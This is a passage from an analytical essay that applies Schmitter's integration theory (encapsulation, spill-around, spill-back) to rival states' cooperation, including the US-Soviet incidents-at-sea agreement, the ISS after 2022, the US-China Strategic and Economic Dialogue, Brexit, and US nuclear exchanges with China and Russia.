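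That meeting produced a protocol against simulated attacks on civilian ships. It extended the same rule to more vessels, which was probably too small a change to fall outside Schmitter's zone of indifference.

The delegations exchanged complaints and explanations, and each side sometimes changed its practices. The US Navy stamped its papers for American and Soviet eyes only. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute article that at a review he attended in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Schoette said this was unheard of in arms control talks.

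The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the agreement's first serious test. Winkler (2022) describes what followed in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. In April 1980 the United States counted eight Soviet violations against a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as breached and demand to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for this kind of conduct. The Americans went but refused the lavish outings of earlier years. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

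The visits were still plainer in 1981. The Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but this time the Americans took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks remained cordial.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, and the Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation at the 1984 review very keen to restore confidence.

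The only long interruption of those years came in 1985, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer. Accounts differ on who called off the meeting. *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, a Los Angeles Times editorial that June, blamed the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, for dropping the social events over the Navy's protests, after which the Soviets pulled out. The U.S. Naval Institute article says Weinberger postponed the meeting himself. The delegations met in November, six months late. The Naval Institute article also notes that the naval reviews continued during the worst of these years, when all other contacts between the two militaries had stopped.

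The naval officers on both sides fit Schmitter's description of contented clients quite well, since their crews were safer and their operations could continue. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, noticed at the time that the Soviet Navy had a further reason to protect the agreement. It was the only Soviet service that dealt directly with an American counterpart, which set it apart. Schmitter also expected outsiders to accept such cooperation, but their acceptance was less secure. Weinberger never tried to end the agreement, but he was willing to use its meetings to protest about something else.

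### Did it prevent incidents?

Pedrozo, citing the retired admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. An earlier decline suggests some caution about crediting the agreement. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, report that incidents also declined markedly from late 1968 through 1969, when no agreement existed, partly because Washington had made its concern known. They rose again in 1970.

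The improvement after 1972 seems different in that it lasted. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had an interest in praising his own service's diplomacy. Better relations could also explain some of the early fall in incidents, but not why there were few in the early 1980s.

Particular episodes are better evidence than the totals. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, though both governments had strong reasons apart from the agreement to avoid one. The harassment after Flight 007 is stronger evidence, because the Soviets stopped it soon after a complaint under the agreement. Lehman also said that the Soviets dropped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review,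 and that the Americans changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers.

The agreement's current status is unclear. The two navies skipped their 2020 consultations because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Nine months later Russia invaded Ukraine. The agreement was still in force in late 2023, but neither navy appears to have announced any consultations since the Moscow meeting. Another military channel, between senior commanders, was closed from autumn 2021 until the two governments agreed to restore it in February 2026, according to the shipping news site gCaptain (2026). If the naval consultations have also lapsed, the agreement may be going dormant after half a century, although captains can follow its rules at sea without the navies meeting.

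### The space station after February 2022

The International Space Station is a much larger project, which the United States and Russia run with Canada, Japan and a group of European countries under a 1998 agreement. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, neither main partner could easily have operated the station alone. Air resistance slowly lowers its orbit, and the Russian section's engines and docked cargo ships provided most of the thrust to raise it again. American solar panels supplied much of the electricity, including some for the Russian section. American gyroscopes kept the station pointing the right way, but relied on Russian thrusters when they reached their limits.

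On the day of the invasion President Joe Biden announced export controls and said they would degrade Russia's space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked publicly who would save the station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation stopped. The crews carried on, and in late March the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei came home with two Russians in a Russian capsule, as planned. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, so that each would still have someone aboard to run its own section if either side's rockets stopped flying. Later that month the new head of Roscosmos said Russia would leave the station after 2024. An American flew on a Soyuz in September and a Russian on a SpaceX capsule in October. The following year Russia committed to staying until 2028.

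Space cooperation outside the station collapsed. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana within days and then stopped supplying rocket engines to American companies. The European Space Agency suspended a joint Mars rover mission due to launch that year and formally ended the partnership in July.

The rover was as scientific, and as remote from questions of sovereignty, as anything on the station, and the European agency and Roscosmos were partners in both. Technical subject matter therefore can't explain why cooperation survived on the station but not on the rover. The two partnerships differed in how hard they were to leave. Europe could store a rover and look for another way to Mars, but nobody could safely divide a station with people living in it.

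By Schmitter's 1970 definition, the station is still a case of encapsulation, since the partners met a crisis with marginal changes and kept both the task and the division of authority. Schmitter's participants stay because they are satisfied and wary of change, but the station's partners stayed at least partly because they could not easily leave. NASA has worked to change that. In June 2022 an American cargo ship tested its ability to raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down, a job earlier plans had given to Russian vehicles. Cooperation of this kind may last only as long as the hardware. The two naval delegations had no shared hardware to keep them together, and either side could have walked out of the reviews in any year.

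### Success by which standard

The Los Angeles Times editorial defended arrangements like the naval one on practical grounds, arguing that Weinberger's disruption of the talks did nothing for Nicholson and deprived his own department of something that had proved useful. Winkler adds that the negotiators had designed the agreement for bad times, when a captain's mistake could look like an act of war. On this view, a small agreement that works during a crisis is more valuable than an ambitious one that governments then abandon, and it makes little sense to fault the naval agreement for failing to end the cold war.

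The historian Yuan Zhang, of Wuhan University, is more critical of the same agreement. He argues that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the result "merely changed the form of confrontation". The terms support much of his account, since neither navy gave up any ships, weapons or missions. Redden and Saunders observe that safer rules let both sides keep gathering intelligence about each other, which they valued. The agreement may even have made the rivalry easier to sustain by lowering the risk of each encounter. Schmitter similarly thought that encapsulated bodies in general do more to reproduce the existing system of states than to transform it.

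These judgements use different standards, and the naval agreement meets only one of them. It probably prevented deaths and perhaps a dangerous escalation, but it does not support the hope that habits of cooperation among specialists will spread to the larger quarrel. After thirteen years of reviews the admirals trusted each other more, yet the two countries were in the middle of an arms build-up. It is also not obvious that negotiators could have achieved both the safety and the wider effects. Other disputes reached the reviews mainly through American protests, over Afghanistan in 1980 and Nicholson in 1985, and the Nicholson protest caused a six-month delay. A broader agenda would have given both sides more occasions for such protests.

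### Ships, sovereignty and the limits of a technical agreement

The naval agreement seems to fit poorly with the claim that organisations encapsulate before they reach high politics, since a collision between nuclear-armed fleets is about as close to high politics as a subject can be. The agreement also had political origins. Redden and Saunders trace it to three causes: fear that an incident could escalate, even to nuclear war; surveillance fleets that had become equally exposed to harassment; and the détente of the early 1970s. Both governments wanted agreements to sign at a summit. Melanson thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy saw it as political.

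The negotiators kept high politics out by making rules for how ships and aircraft behave when they meet and leaving aside the question of why they were there. This was possible because both navies claimed the right to sail anywhere on the high seas and expected to go on using it. The restraint broke down where the two sides disagreed about navigation rights. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea and the Americans had entered to assert a right of passage. Schmitter's claim therefore holds up better if "indivisible" refers to the question in dispute rather than to whether the people discussing it are in the military.

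The United States and China have had much more trouble making the same division. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, also provides for regular talks on safety at sea, and in 2014 they added written rules of behaviour. But most of the dangerous encounters take place within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, where Beijing regards American surveillance as a threat to its sovereignty and Washington regards it as lawful. Redden and Saunders argue that Chinese crews take risks on purpose, to make these missions more dangerous and get the Americans to stop. If they are right, a rule about safe distances favours the United States, because it makes the missions easier to continue. The proposed channel for AI incidents would face a similar problem if one government thought the other could use accident reports to slow its AI development.

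The U.S. Naval Institute article adds two reasons why the Chinese arrangement has been less steady than the Soviet one. The two sides now often publicise encounters that the Soviet and American navies would have discussed in private, which makes it hard for an admiral to admit a pilot's mistake. The agreement is also between defence ministries rather than governments, so Chinese leaders have found it easy to order their ministry to break off contact, usually after an American action over Taiwan.

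The talks have nevertheless resumed each time. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, military contacts in general stopped for more than a year, but officials discussed the collision under the maritime agreement in Guam that September and in Beijing that December. After another break, President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen the military channels. In November 2026 the two militaries held their second working group meeting of the year and the annual session in Shanghai, where they reviewed how the rules of behaviour had worked over the past year and set the agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

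## Spill-around: more subjects, no more authority

The American and Soviet navies limited their talks to one subject, but other governments keep adding subjects without giving anyone the power to make decisions for them. Schmitter called this spill-around and thought it was a particularly attractive and easy way to expand cooperation.

### Why governments find it easy

Schmitter's explanation is that governments always have plenty of subjects they have not yet taken up together and that few people argue about. Two countries that dispute an island can still share information on earthquakes, lake pollution or smuggled ivory. A new forum is easy to set up, since it needs only a date, a room and a willing ministry on the other side. It can consult and recommend but cannot overrule anyone, so a minister who expects to dislike the results has little reason to oppose it. Ministers would examine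 a proposal for a joint court much more closely.

Ministries also have their own reasons to join. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue was the yearly meeting of American and Chinese ministers under President Barack Obama. In an interview in The China Project, *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021), the former American diplomat Susan Thornton recalled that the State and Treasury departments mainly set the agenda at first. Other cabinet secretaries then wanted to meet their Chinese counterparts, so the organisers added their subjects, including how to set up national parks, without anyone having to decide that cooperation as a whole should broaden.

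Cooperation on coal and steel expanded for a different reason, because the common market in steel depended on common rules for rail freight. Talks between two countries about national parks don't depend on whether they also discuss malaria. When governments pick subjects because they cause no trouble, cooperation on one is unlikely to require cooperation on another, and governments can keep adding subjects for years before anyone has to ask who decides.

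### Central America before and after the war

Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica shared a nutrition institute from 1949. By 1963 they had added a development bank, a corporation to run air navigation, and a common market with its own secretariat. Each body had its own task and staff, and none could give orders to the others. Wionczek (1970) recalled in *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration* that the common market had long looked like an outstanding success, while the larger Latin American Free Trade Association had just publicly admitted failure.

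Schmitter was less sure that success of this kind amounted to integration. In 1967 he presented a paper in which he asked whether Central America was a case of spillover or spill-around. By 1970, when he published *Central American Integration*, he had added encapsulation to the question and begun to write about "self-encapsulation" in the region, an idea that distinguishes how well an organisation performs from whether integration is advancing.

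He later concluded from Central America and the free trade association that, outside western Europe, changes in trade, interest groups and the expectations of elites are usually too small and uneven to push governments into raising scope and authority together. His field work also convinced him that rapid progress can do harm. Governments in poorer countries can absorb only so much change at a time, even change they want, and may turn defensive if trade grows faster than officials can cope with.

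In July 1969 El Salvador invaded Honduras, which had begun to expel Salvadoran settlers from its land. The fighting lasted about four days. Honduras closed its territory to Salvadoran goods, and at the end of 1970 it put tariffs back on imports from the market's other members. It had complained for years that its neighbours were getting most of the new industry, so the war alone does not explain its departure.

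The development bank and the air navigation corporation carried on, and both countries that had fought remained members. Spill-around helped here because no central body held the organisations together, so the breakdown of one did not bring down the rest. But for the same reason, none of them had any say over the quarrel that led to the war.

### China, Japan and South Korea

The governments of China, Japan and South Korea began to cooperate as a group in 1999, in response to the Asian financial crisis. In 2025 the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, their joint office in Seoul, counted 21 ministerial-level meetings and more than 70 other consultative mechanisms. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had earlier given a total of more than 70 that included about 20 ministerial meetings, so the participants do not agree on what they are counting.

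Their leaders have met much less regularly. *Japan-China-ROK Trilateral Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) records summits in November 2015, May 2018 and December 2019. The next came more than four years later, in May 2024. The pandemic explains part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Even the foreign ministers did not meet between August 2019 and November 2023, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *Foreign Affairs*.

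The number of forums does not depend much on whether the leaders are meeting. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ANNEX* (2018) lists what took place between the 2015 and 2018 summits, including meetings on health, culture, the environment and finance. The three education ministers held their first meeting in January 2016, more than two years before the next summit. The environment ministers met for the eighteenth time that April.

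The meetings' modest results help explain why they caused so little friction. According to summaries of early sessions published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the environment ministers reaffirmed in 2000 that their meeting was an important forum. In 2001 they exchanged views on recent progress and noted with pleasure that their leaders had spoken highly of the forum.

The secretariat, which opened in 2011, supports the meetings and runs some projects of its own. The three governments had no permanent office before, so their joint authority has perhaps risen slightly, but the secretariat cannot require them to meet. Its head told China Daily that the leaders agreed at the 2024 summit to "strive" to strengthen their cooperation by meeting regularly.

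In November 2025 China postponed a meeting of the three culture ministers because it objected to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Culture has little to do with Taiwan, but China could withhold the meeting with almost no harm to itself. Because such forums require little of their members, they are easy to start and also easy to suspend.

### The Strategic and Economic Dialogue

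The United States and China held eight rounds of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue between 2009 and 2016. Twelve American cabinet officials and agency heads attended the first, along with fifteen Chinese ministers, vice ministers and agency heads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)*. Thornton estimated that more than a hundred Chinese officials flew in for a typical Washington round. For one such round, her colleagues used curtains to divide the atrium of the Reagan Building, a large government complex, into meeting rooms.

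The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue had an economic track and a strategic track. The strategic track covered foreign policy, security, energy, the environment and science, and the governments published its results as numbered lists. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2010 Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2010) has 26 entries. Segal (2015), in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, noted that the total five years later was 127, none of them an agreement on cyberspace. Yang (2016), in *Remarks by State Councilor Yang Jiechi At the Closing Session*, gave only a rounded figure for the last round.

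| Year | Outcomes, strategic track | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 26 | Reactor safety, illegal logging |
| 2011 | 48 | A new security dialogue that included senior officers |
| 2012 | 50 | Clean cookstoves, shale gas |
| 2013 | 91 | Working groups on cyber issues and climate change |
| 2014 | 116 | Outer space, disability, earthquakes |
| 2015 | 127 | "Green Ports", carbon capture |
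| 2016 | more than 100 | Ocean conservation, civil aviation |

These figures overstate how fast cooperation grew. In 2012 one entry covered talks on Korea, Iran and Syria, but the U.S. State Department's list for 2013 has a separate entry for each country. Some entries record very little. The list that the Chinese Embassy in the United States issued in 2011 includes the two governments' support for a solar-house competition at Peking University. At least nine of the 26 outcomes in 2010 mainly report a meeting or a promise to hold another.

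Other entries came back year after year. In 2010 the two governments were working towards a Chinese garden at the National Arboretum in Washington. The U.S. State Department's 2012 list gave 2013 as the expected start of construction, and its 2014 list gave a hoped-for start by the end of June 2016. Joint patrols against illegal driftnet fishing, some of the most practical work on the lists, had begun in 1993, long before the Dialogue existed. The 2013 list reports that 81 Chinese officers had sailed with the U.S. Coast Guard since then and that the patrols had led to 18 interdictions and enforcement actions. The 2014 list gives a lower running total of 79 officers and the same 18 actions.

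Even allowing for all this, scope did rise. The security dialogue of 2011 brought in generals and defence officials, and a working group took up cyber issues, on which the two governments accused each other of spying. By Nye's measure of political distance, those additions count for more than another forum on biofuels. But much of the growth was on easier subjects. Of the 127 outcomes in 2015, 44 concerned climate, energy or the environment, where American and Chinese interests were closest, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2015).

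The talks gained hardly any authority over the two governments. The usual verbs in the lists of results are "decided to hold", "reaffirmed" and "welcomed". The governments signed some memoranda of understanding, but created no body that could interpret a promise or rule that one of them had broken it. China suspended the cyber working group in May 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. At the final round in 2016, Yang Jiechi, who led the strategic track for China, announced more than 100 results. In the same speech he said that China's position of not accepting international arbitration over the South China Sea "remains unchanged and will not change".

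The Dialogue ended without a formal withdrawal. In April 2017 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping replaced it with four smaller dialogues, most of which met only once.

### One decision against a preference

A useful sign that cooperation has deepened is a decision that a participant accepted against its own preference because of the arrangement. The number of forums cannot show this. The European Community has many examples of such decisions. In 1979, its court ruled that West Germany could not keep out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing too little alcohol, even though the German government had defended the restriction in court.

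A decision the government wanted anyway does not count as evidence of an arrangement's authority, since the arrangement may only have recorded it. A concession the other side obtained by threatening sanctions does not count either, because the threat would have worked without the arrangement. A single decision shows only that an arrangement has some authority. Showing that its authority has grown requires a decision of a kind that the same government could earlier have refused.

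The 1972 naval agreement, though narrow, arguably meets this standard, because the Soviet Navy stopped harassing the ships searching for Flight 007 after the United States complained under the agreement. The best candidate from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue is its work on a marine reserve that the United States wanted in Antarctica's Ross Sea. For a time, Chinese officials would not discuss the reserve. Thornton said the Americans eventually learned through the Dialogue that China's coast guard had some authority over the decision, and got a meeting with the right person there. She doubted that this official would have met them without the Dialogue's high-level backing. The 2013 and 2014 lists both include a promise to work closely on the reserve. The international commission responsible for Antarctic marine life approved it in October 2016.

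That commission decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the reserve. However, the negotiators had added an expiry date and a zone for krill research fishing, and the Chinese government may have come to find the plan acceptable. Thornton's account is good evidence that the Dialogue gave the Americans access and a chance to persuade, but it does not show that China accepted something it still opposed. It is hard to find even this strong a possible example from the meetings of China, Japan and South Korea.

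The test is limited because preferences are difficult to observe. A government may present a concession as its own idea to save face, or exaggerate its reluctance in order to get something in return. An arrangement that works in private could therefore pass the test without outsiders knowing. That excuse is weaker for a dialogue that published hundreds of results, and it will be weaker for AI forums too if they multiply and publicise what they do.

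### Contacts or display

Supporters of broad, shallow dialogue argue that it builds relationships that governments can use later, including to reach binding agreements. The fullest evidence comes from an audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue that two American organisations published in 2021. Six researchers reviewed more than 900 outcomes from 2010 to 2016 for measurable commitments, then searched public records for signs that the governments had kept them, and interviewed officials. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021) reports that China kept the vast majority of its commitments.

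That finding counters the view that Chinese promises were worthless, but a government will also keep promises that require little of it. A common criticism of the Dialogue was that China committed only to what it already intended to do. Daniel Jasper, who helped lead the audit, conceded in an interview with The China Project that the data could show correlation but not causation. He argued that even if the critics were right, the United States had gained a chance to influence how China carried out its plans. Some officials the auditors interviewed also said that the State and Treasury departments claimed credit for results that the Dialogue had nothing to do with.

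The case for contacts is independent of the compliance figures. Rorry Daniels, another of the auditors, said that when a crisis came up outside the agenda, American officials already knew whom to call and what that person cared about. She also described how years of work on infectious disease led up to a joint response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in west Africa. American and Chinese health officials had worked together since the SARS epidemic of the early 2000s. Against Ebola, the Americans supplied much of the expertise, and China paid for and set up containment centres.

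Jasper also described an effect inside the Chinese government. When talks between junior officials stalled, ministers would agree on a broad statement of principle. Senior Chinese officials could then take the parts that suited them and tell their staff to make progress before the next round. On this account, the vague statements had some effect, but the orders came from Beijing, not from any joint body.

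Climate cooperation is the strongest evidence that such contacts can lead to binding agreements. The two governments set up a climate working group in 2013, announced national targets together in November 2014, and formally joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016. Their contacts probably helped to produce that treaty, which binds its members to report on their emissions but leaves the most contested decision, the choice of targets, to each country.

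Critics, however, complained that the Dialogue treated every subject as equally important and made no decisions at its meetings. Thornton recalled that officials spent many hours on protocol, including how to arrange the chairs, and some ministers told the auditors that they had only a few minutes to speak. Long lists also gave both governments something to show for their effort. Shortly before the 2015 round, Yang's *China-US Cooperation Benefits the Two Countries and the World* (2015) cited more than 700 "deliverables" as evidence that the Dialogue was working.

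The complaint about wasted effort seems only partly right. An official who works on wildlife smuggling would not otherwise have been negotiating over the South China Sea, so most of the forums took little effort away from harder subjects. They did use up the time of ministers, who had two days a year together. The complaint about display is more serious, because a growing list can persuade governments and the public that relations are improving when the main disputes are no closer to being settled.

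The contacts were most useful where both governments already wanted the same result, and they did not last long once one side grew suspicious. After Ebola, the United States and China agreed to help set up a disease control centre for Africa. Early in the Trump administration, the United States pulled out because it feared what China would do with Africans' health data, and China went ahead with the project alone.

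## Spill-back: withdrawal from what was agreed

Spill-back is a retreat in which cooperation loses both scope and authority. The United States made a smaller retreat when it pulled out of the African disease control centre, giving up one project among hundreds.

### Who leaves, and when

In Schmitter's account, the government most likely to retreat is one that watches closely whether its partners are gaining more than it is, and that has few other reasons to stay. Those reasons might be interest groups organised across the border, a public that feels it belongs to the region, or the international standing that membership brings. Interest groups have the most direct effect. A minister can leave a river commission with little opposition unless groups have organised around it, such as a joint association of fishermen from both banks who rely on its water tests.

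Schmitter thought withdrawal was easiest early on, because a new arrangement has cost little, nobody depends on it yet, and few people feel attached to it. He credited his emphasis on "sunken costs", the money and effort an organisation has already put in, to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to stay, since leaving will not bring it back. But a government that leaves the river commission after thirty years must either do without the flood forecasts its farmers now plan around or pay to build its own forecasting service, whereas in the first year it would have lost only an office lease.

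If Schmitter was right, withdrawals should cluster in the early years and come mostly from members who feel cheated. Old arrangements with loyal clients should be hard to abandon.

### Turning the theory around

Schmitter wrote in 2002 that a comprehensive theory of integration "should potentially be a theory of disintegration". The euro crisis gave him a reason to attempt one. In *Transcending or Descending?*, Lefkofridi and Schmitter (2015) returned to the 1970 model of decision cycles and asked whether the crisis would help or harm the European Union.

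In the 1970 model, crises usually lead an established union to expand its cooperation, because the specialists can settle quarrels in their own field among themselves. Lefkofridi and Schmitter doubted that the euro crisis would be so benign, and in 2016 they set out the conditions that make a crisis dangerous. A shock from outside hits members unevenly, and the joint institutions may lack the means to respond. It can raise questions of identity and security that joint officials have no mandate to settle. If the same countries lose on one issue after another, the members may split into fixed camps. Voters and parties also take an interest, so experts can no longer settle things quietly.

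The two political scientists also listed the assumptions neofunctionalists make about a successful union, and compared eight of them with the European record. They reasoned that each assumption that failed made disintegration somewhat more likely, and that the likelihood would rise steeply if many failed.

| Supposition | Evidence they used | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Members trade more with each other, and none dominates | EU trade statistics | Trade grew, but Germany was far ahead of the rest |
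| The public sees the benefits | Surveys on whether membership had helped the country, 2007 and 2011 | Many people saw benefits, but the share fell everywhere except Finland |
| Members expect security above all | Surveys on who should decide defence policy, 1989–1995 | Opinion split about evenly between national and joint decisions |
| Experts lead, and largely agree | Studies of expert groups and of economic policy in the crisis | Held, though American and European economists later diverged over austerity |
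| Governments respect joint decisions | Court actions against member states, 1952–2010 | Compliance varied widely, and so did the consequences of breaking rules |
| Poorer members catch up | Growth and unemployment figures | Failed: unemployment in 2014–2015 ranged from 4.7% in Germany to 22.5% in Greece |
| Integration moves in small steps | The growth of EU law and court cases | Held, by and large |
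| Conflict draws in the public, on balance in favour | Protests, party politics and the 2015 Greek referendum | The public became involved, but much of it opposed EU policy |

Some of this evidence was too old for the purpose. The decades-long survey series on whether Europeans would be sorry if the union were scrapped ended in 2004, before the crisis began. The reasoning also has a gap, because poorer members' failure to catch up could mean either that the union is weakening or that neofunctionalists were wrong to think it needed them to catch up. Lefkofridi and Schmitter allowed for both readings, but their figures cannot show which is right.

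They lacked the space to test six further suppositions, including that every member is a democracy, that the same countries do not always lose, and that people see the whole process as fair. Those suppositions matter most for cooperation between rivals, who can meet few of them.

### Brexit

Before the British referendum on European Union membership, Lefkofridi and Schmitter gave a British exit as an example of spill-back. In June 2016 about 52% of voters chose to leave, and the United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, after 47 years as a member.

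Britain stood out on two measures. In 2013, Britain, Greece and Malta were the only members that traded more with the rest of the world than with the union. Around 70% of British respondents saw themselves as purely national citizens, the highest share among the fifteen older members, and that share had not fallen between 2000 and 2010 as it had in most of the others. British politicians had also complained for decades that the country paid in more than it got back. All this closely matches Schmitter's description of a government likely to leave.

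Lefkofridi and Schmitter, however, used court statistics to rank sixteen countries by how often they had failed to meet their obligations from 2007 to 2011. Britain came fifteenth, with the second-fewest failures. A government can evidently keep the rules and still want to leave. Nor does a poor record necessarily mean that a government wants to leave, since Italy, which had the worst, is still a member.

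Britain left the EU after decades of membership, which counts against the idea that withdrawal happens early. Its exit gives more support to the idea that withdrawal becomes difficult and expensive. The government took three and a half years after the referendum to leave, and it has since paid to rejoin some of what it left, including the EU's research programme in 2024.

Schmitter had also expected a single defector to halt the whole process, but Britain's departure did not. Brexit was spill-back only for Britain, for which scope and authority both collapsed. The other 27 members kept their joint tasks and institutions, and in July 2020 they agreed to borrow €750 billion together to recover from the pandemic, although several had refused joint borrowing during the euro crisis.

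Lefkofridi and Schmitter gave no date or probability, so nobody can say their forecast failed. Webber (2019) sets a fairer standard, that a theory of this kind should at least get the overall direction right. He finds that a rival approach explains the trends of that decade better than either the optimistic theories, including neofunctionalism, or the pessimistic ones.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

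In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to open scientific contacts with China's nuclear establishment, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). The department runs the three American nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Their main counterparts were the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, according to *The Cox Report and the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999).

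The scientists worked on verifying compliance with a nuclear test ban, controlling exports of nuclear technology, and guarding and counting nuclear material to prevent theft. In July 1998 they set up a joint demonstration at an institute in Beijing, with sensors, seals and computerised accounts of the kind a secure storage site would use. The exchange had few other measurable results. It destroyed no weapons, and the demonstration did not secure a working storage site. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, wrote that the payoff to national security was "just beginning" when the exchange stopped.

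The laboratory exchange ended in the aftermath of a congressional investigation that began with a different subject. In July 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether two American space companies had illegally helped China's missile programme. The committee then turned to spying at the weapons laboratories, as the Arms Control Association recounts. In its public report of May 1999, it alleged that China had stolen secrets about all the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It also recommended that five agencies examine the risks of scientific exchanges, according to the Acronym Institute.

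Several scientists thought the committee had treated the exchange unfairly. Di Capua denied that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without supervision, saying that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had listed losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation. Both men also contributed to a longer critique from Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Di Capua had a stake in the programme, but outsiders and some committee members also questioned the committee's conclusions. China denied stealing anything. More recently, Hecker (2026), drawing on many years in the American weapons complex, has disputed the common American belief that China's nuclear programme succeeded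 mainly by theft.

The dates support the scientists on the best-known charge, which concerned the W-88 warhead. That charge rested on a Chinese document from 1988, six years before Einhorn made his request, so whatever China had learned by then had not come from the exchange. The FBI's case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist suspected of passing on secrets, collapsed in 2000.

The exchange's age fits Schmitter's account, since the exchange was only a few years old and hardly anyone outside the laboratories depended on it. His point about cross-border groups fits less well. An engineer in the coal and steel business who had friends across the border advocated more cooperation, but in a weapons laboratory the same friendships can attract the attention of counterintelligence. Wang, who has studied American and Chinese scientists in arms control, asks how far a network of American-educated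 Chinese scientists on both sides of the Pacific can help on subjects as sensitive as nuclear weapons. The Cox Report suggests one limit. A closer-knit group might have had more people to defend the exchange in Washington, but it would also have given the committee more contacts to worry about.

Civilian nuclear cooperation between the United States and China continued after the exchange between their weapons laboratories closed. The two governments had signed a separate agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in 1998, and they later used it for nuclear security, including a training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016. The laboratory exchange was still closed in 2014. That year the physicist Hui Zhang proposed reviving it with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

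### Russian missiles, uranium and plutonium

The United States put far more into nuclear security work with Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, large stocks of bomb material and a government that could barely pay the guards. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to fund a programme to deal with the danger. The Americans provided money, equipment and technical advice, and the Russians opened some of their most secret sites.

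By the programme's count, more than 7,600 warheads across the former Soviet Union had been deactivated by 2013, more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 33 missile submarines dismantled. Under a separate commercial deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. That deal ended because both sides had done what they promised, so it was not a case of spill-back.

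The retreat came in two stages with different causes. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the programme's legal agreement on the same terms when it expired the following June. The agreement dated from Russia's poorest years and made Russia responsible for almost any accident, including one caused by an American contractor. By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work and no longer wanted to be an aid recipient. The two governments replaced the agreement with a narrower one, which kept the work on securing nuclear material but dropped the joint dismantling of Russian missiles and submarines. This is close to what Schmitter described, where a participant finds the terms unfair and cuts back.

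In March 2014, Russia annexed Crimea. The Department of Energy stopped most visits and meetings between its scientists and Russian ones, and Congress restricted funding. In December, Russian officials told the Americans that, starting in 2015, they would no longer accept help with security at most of their sites. The cooperation had now shrunk in both scope and authority, and this time the main cause was outside the work itself.

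In October 2016, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's plutonium disposal agreement with the United States, for a mixture of the two causes. Each country had promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States, facing huge costs, wanted to dilute and bury its share instead of burning it in reactors as agreed, and Russia objected. But Putin's conditions for returning to the agreement also included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of American forces in eastern Europe. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

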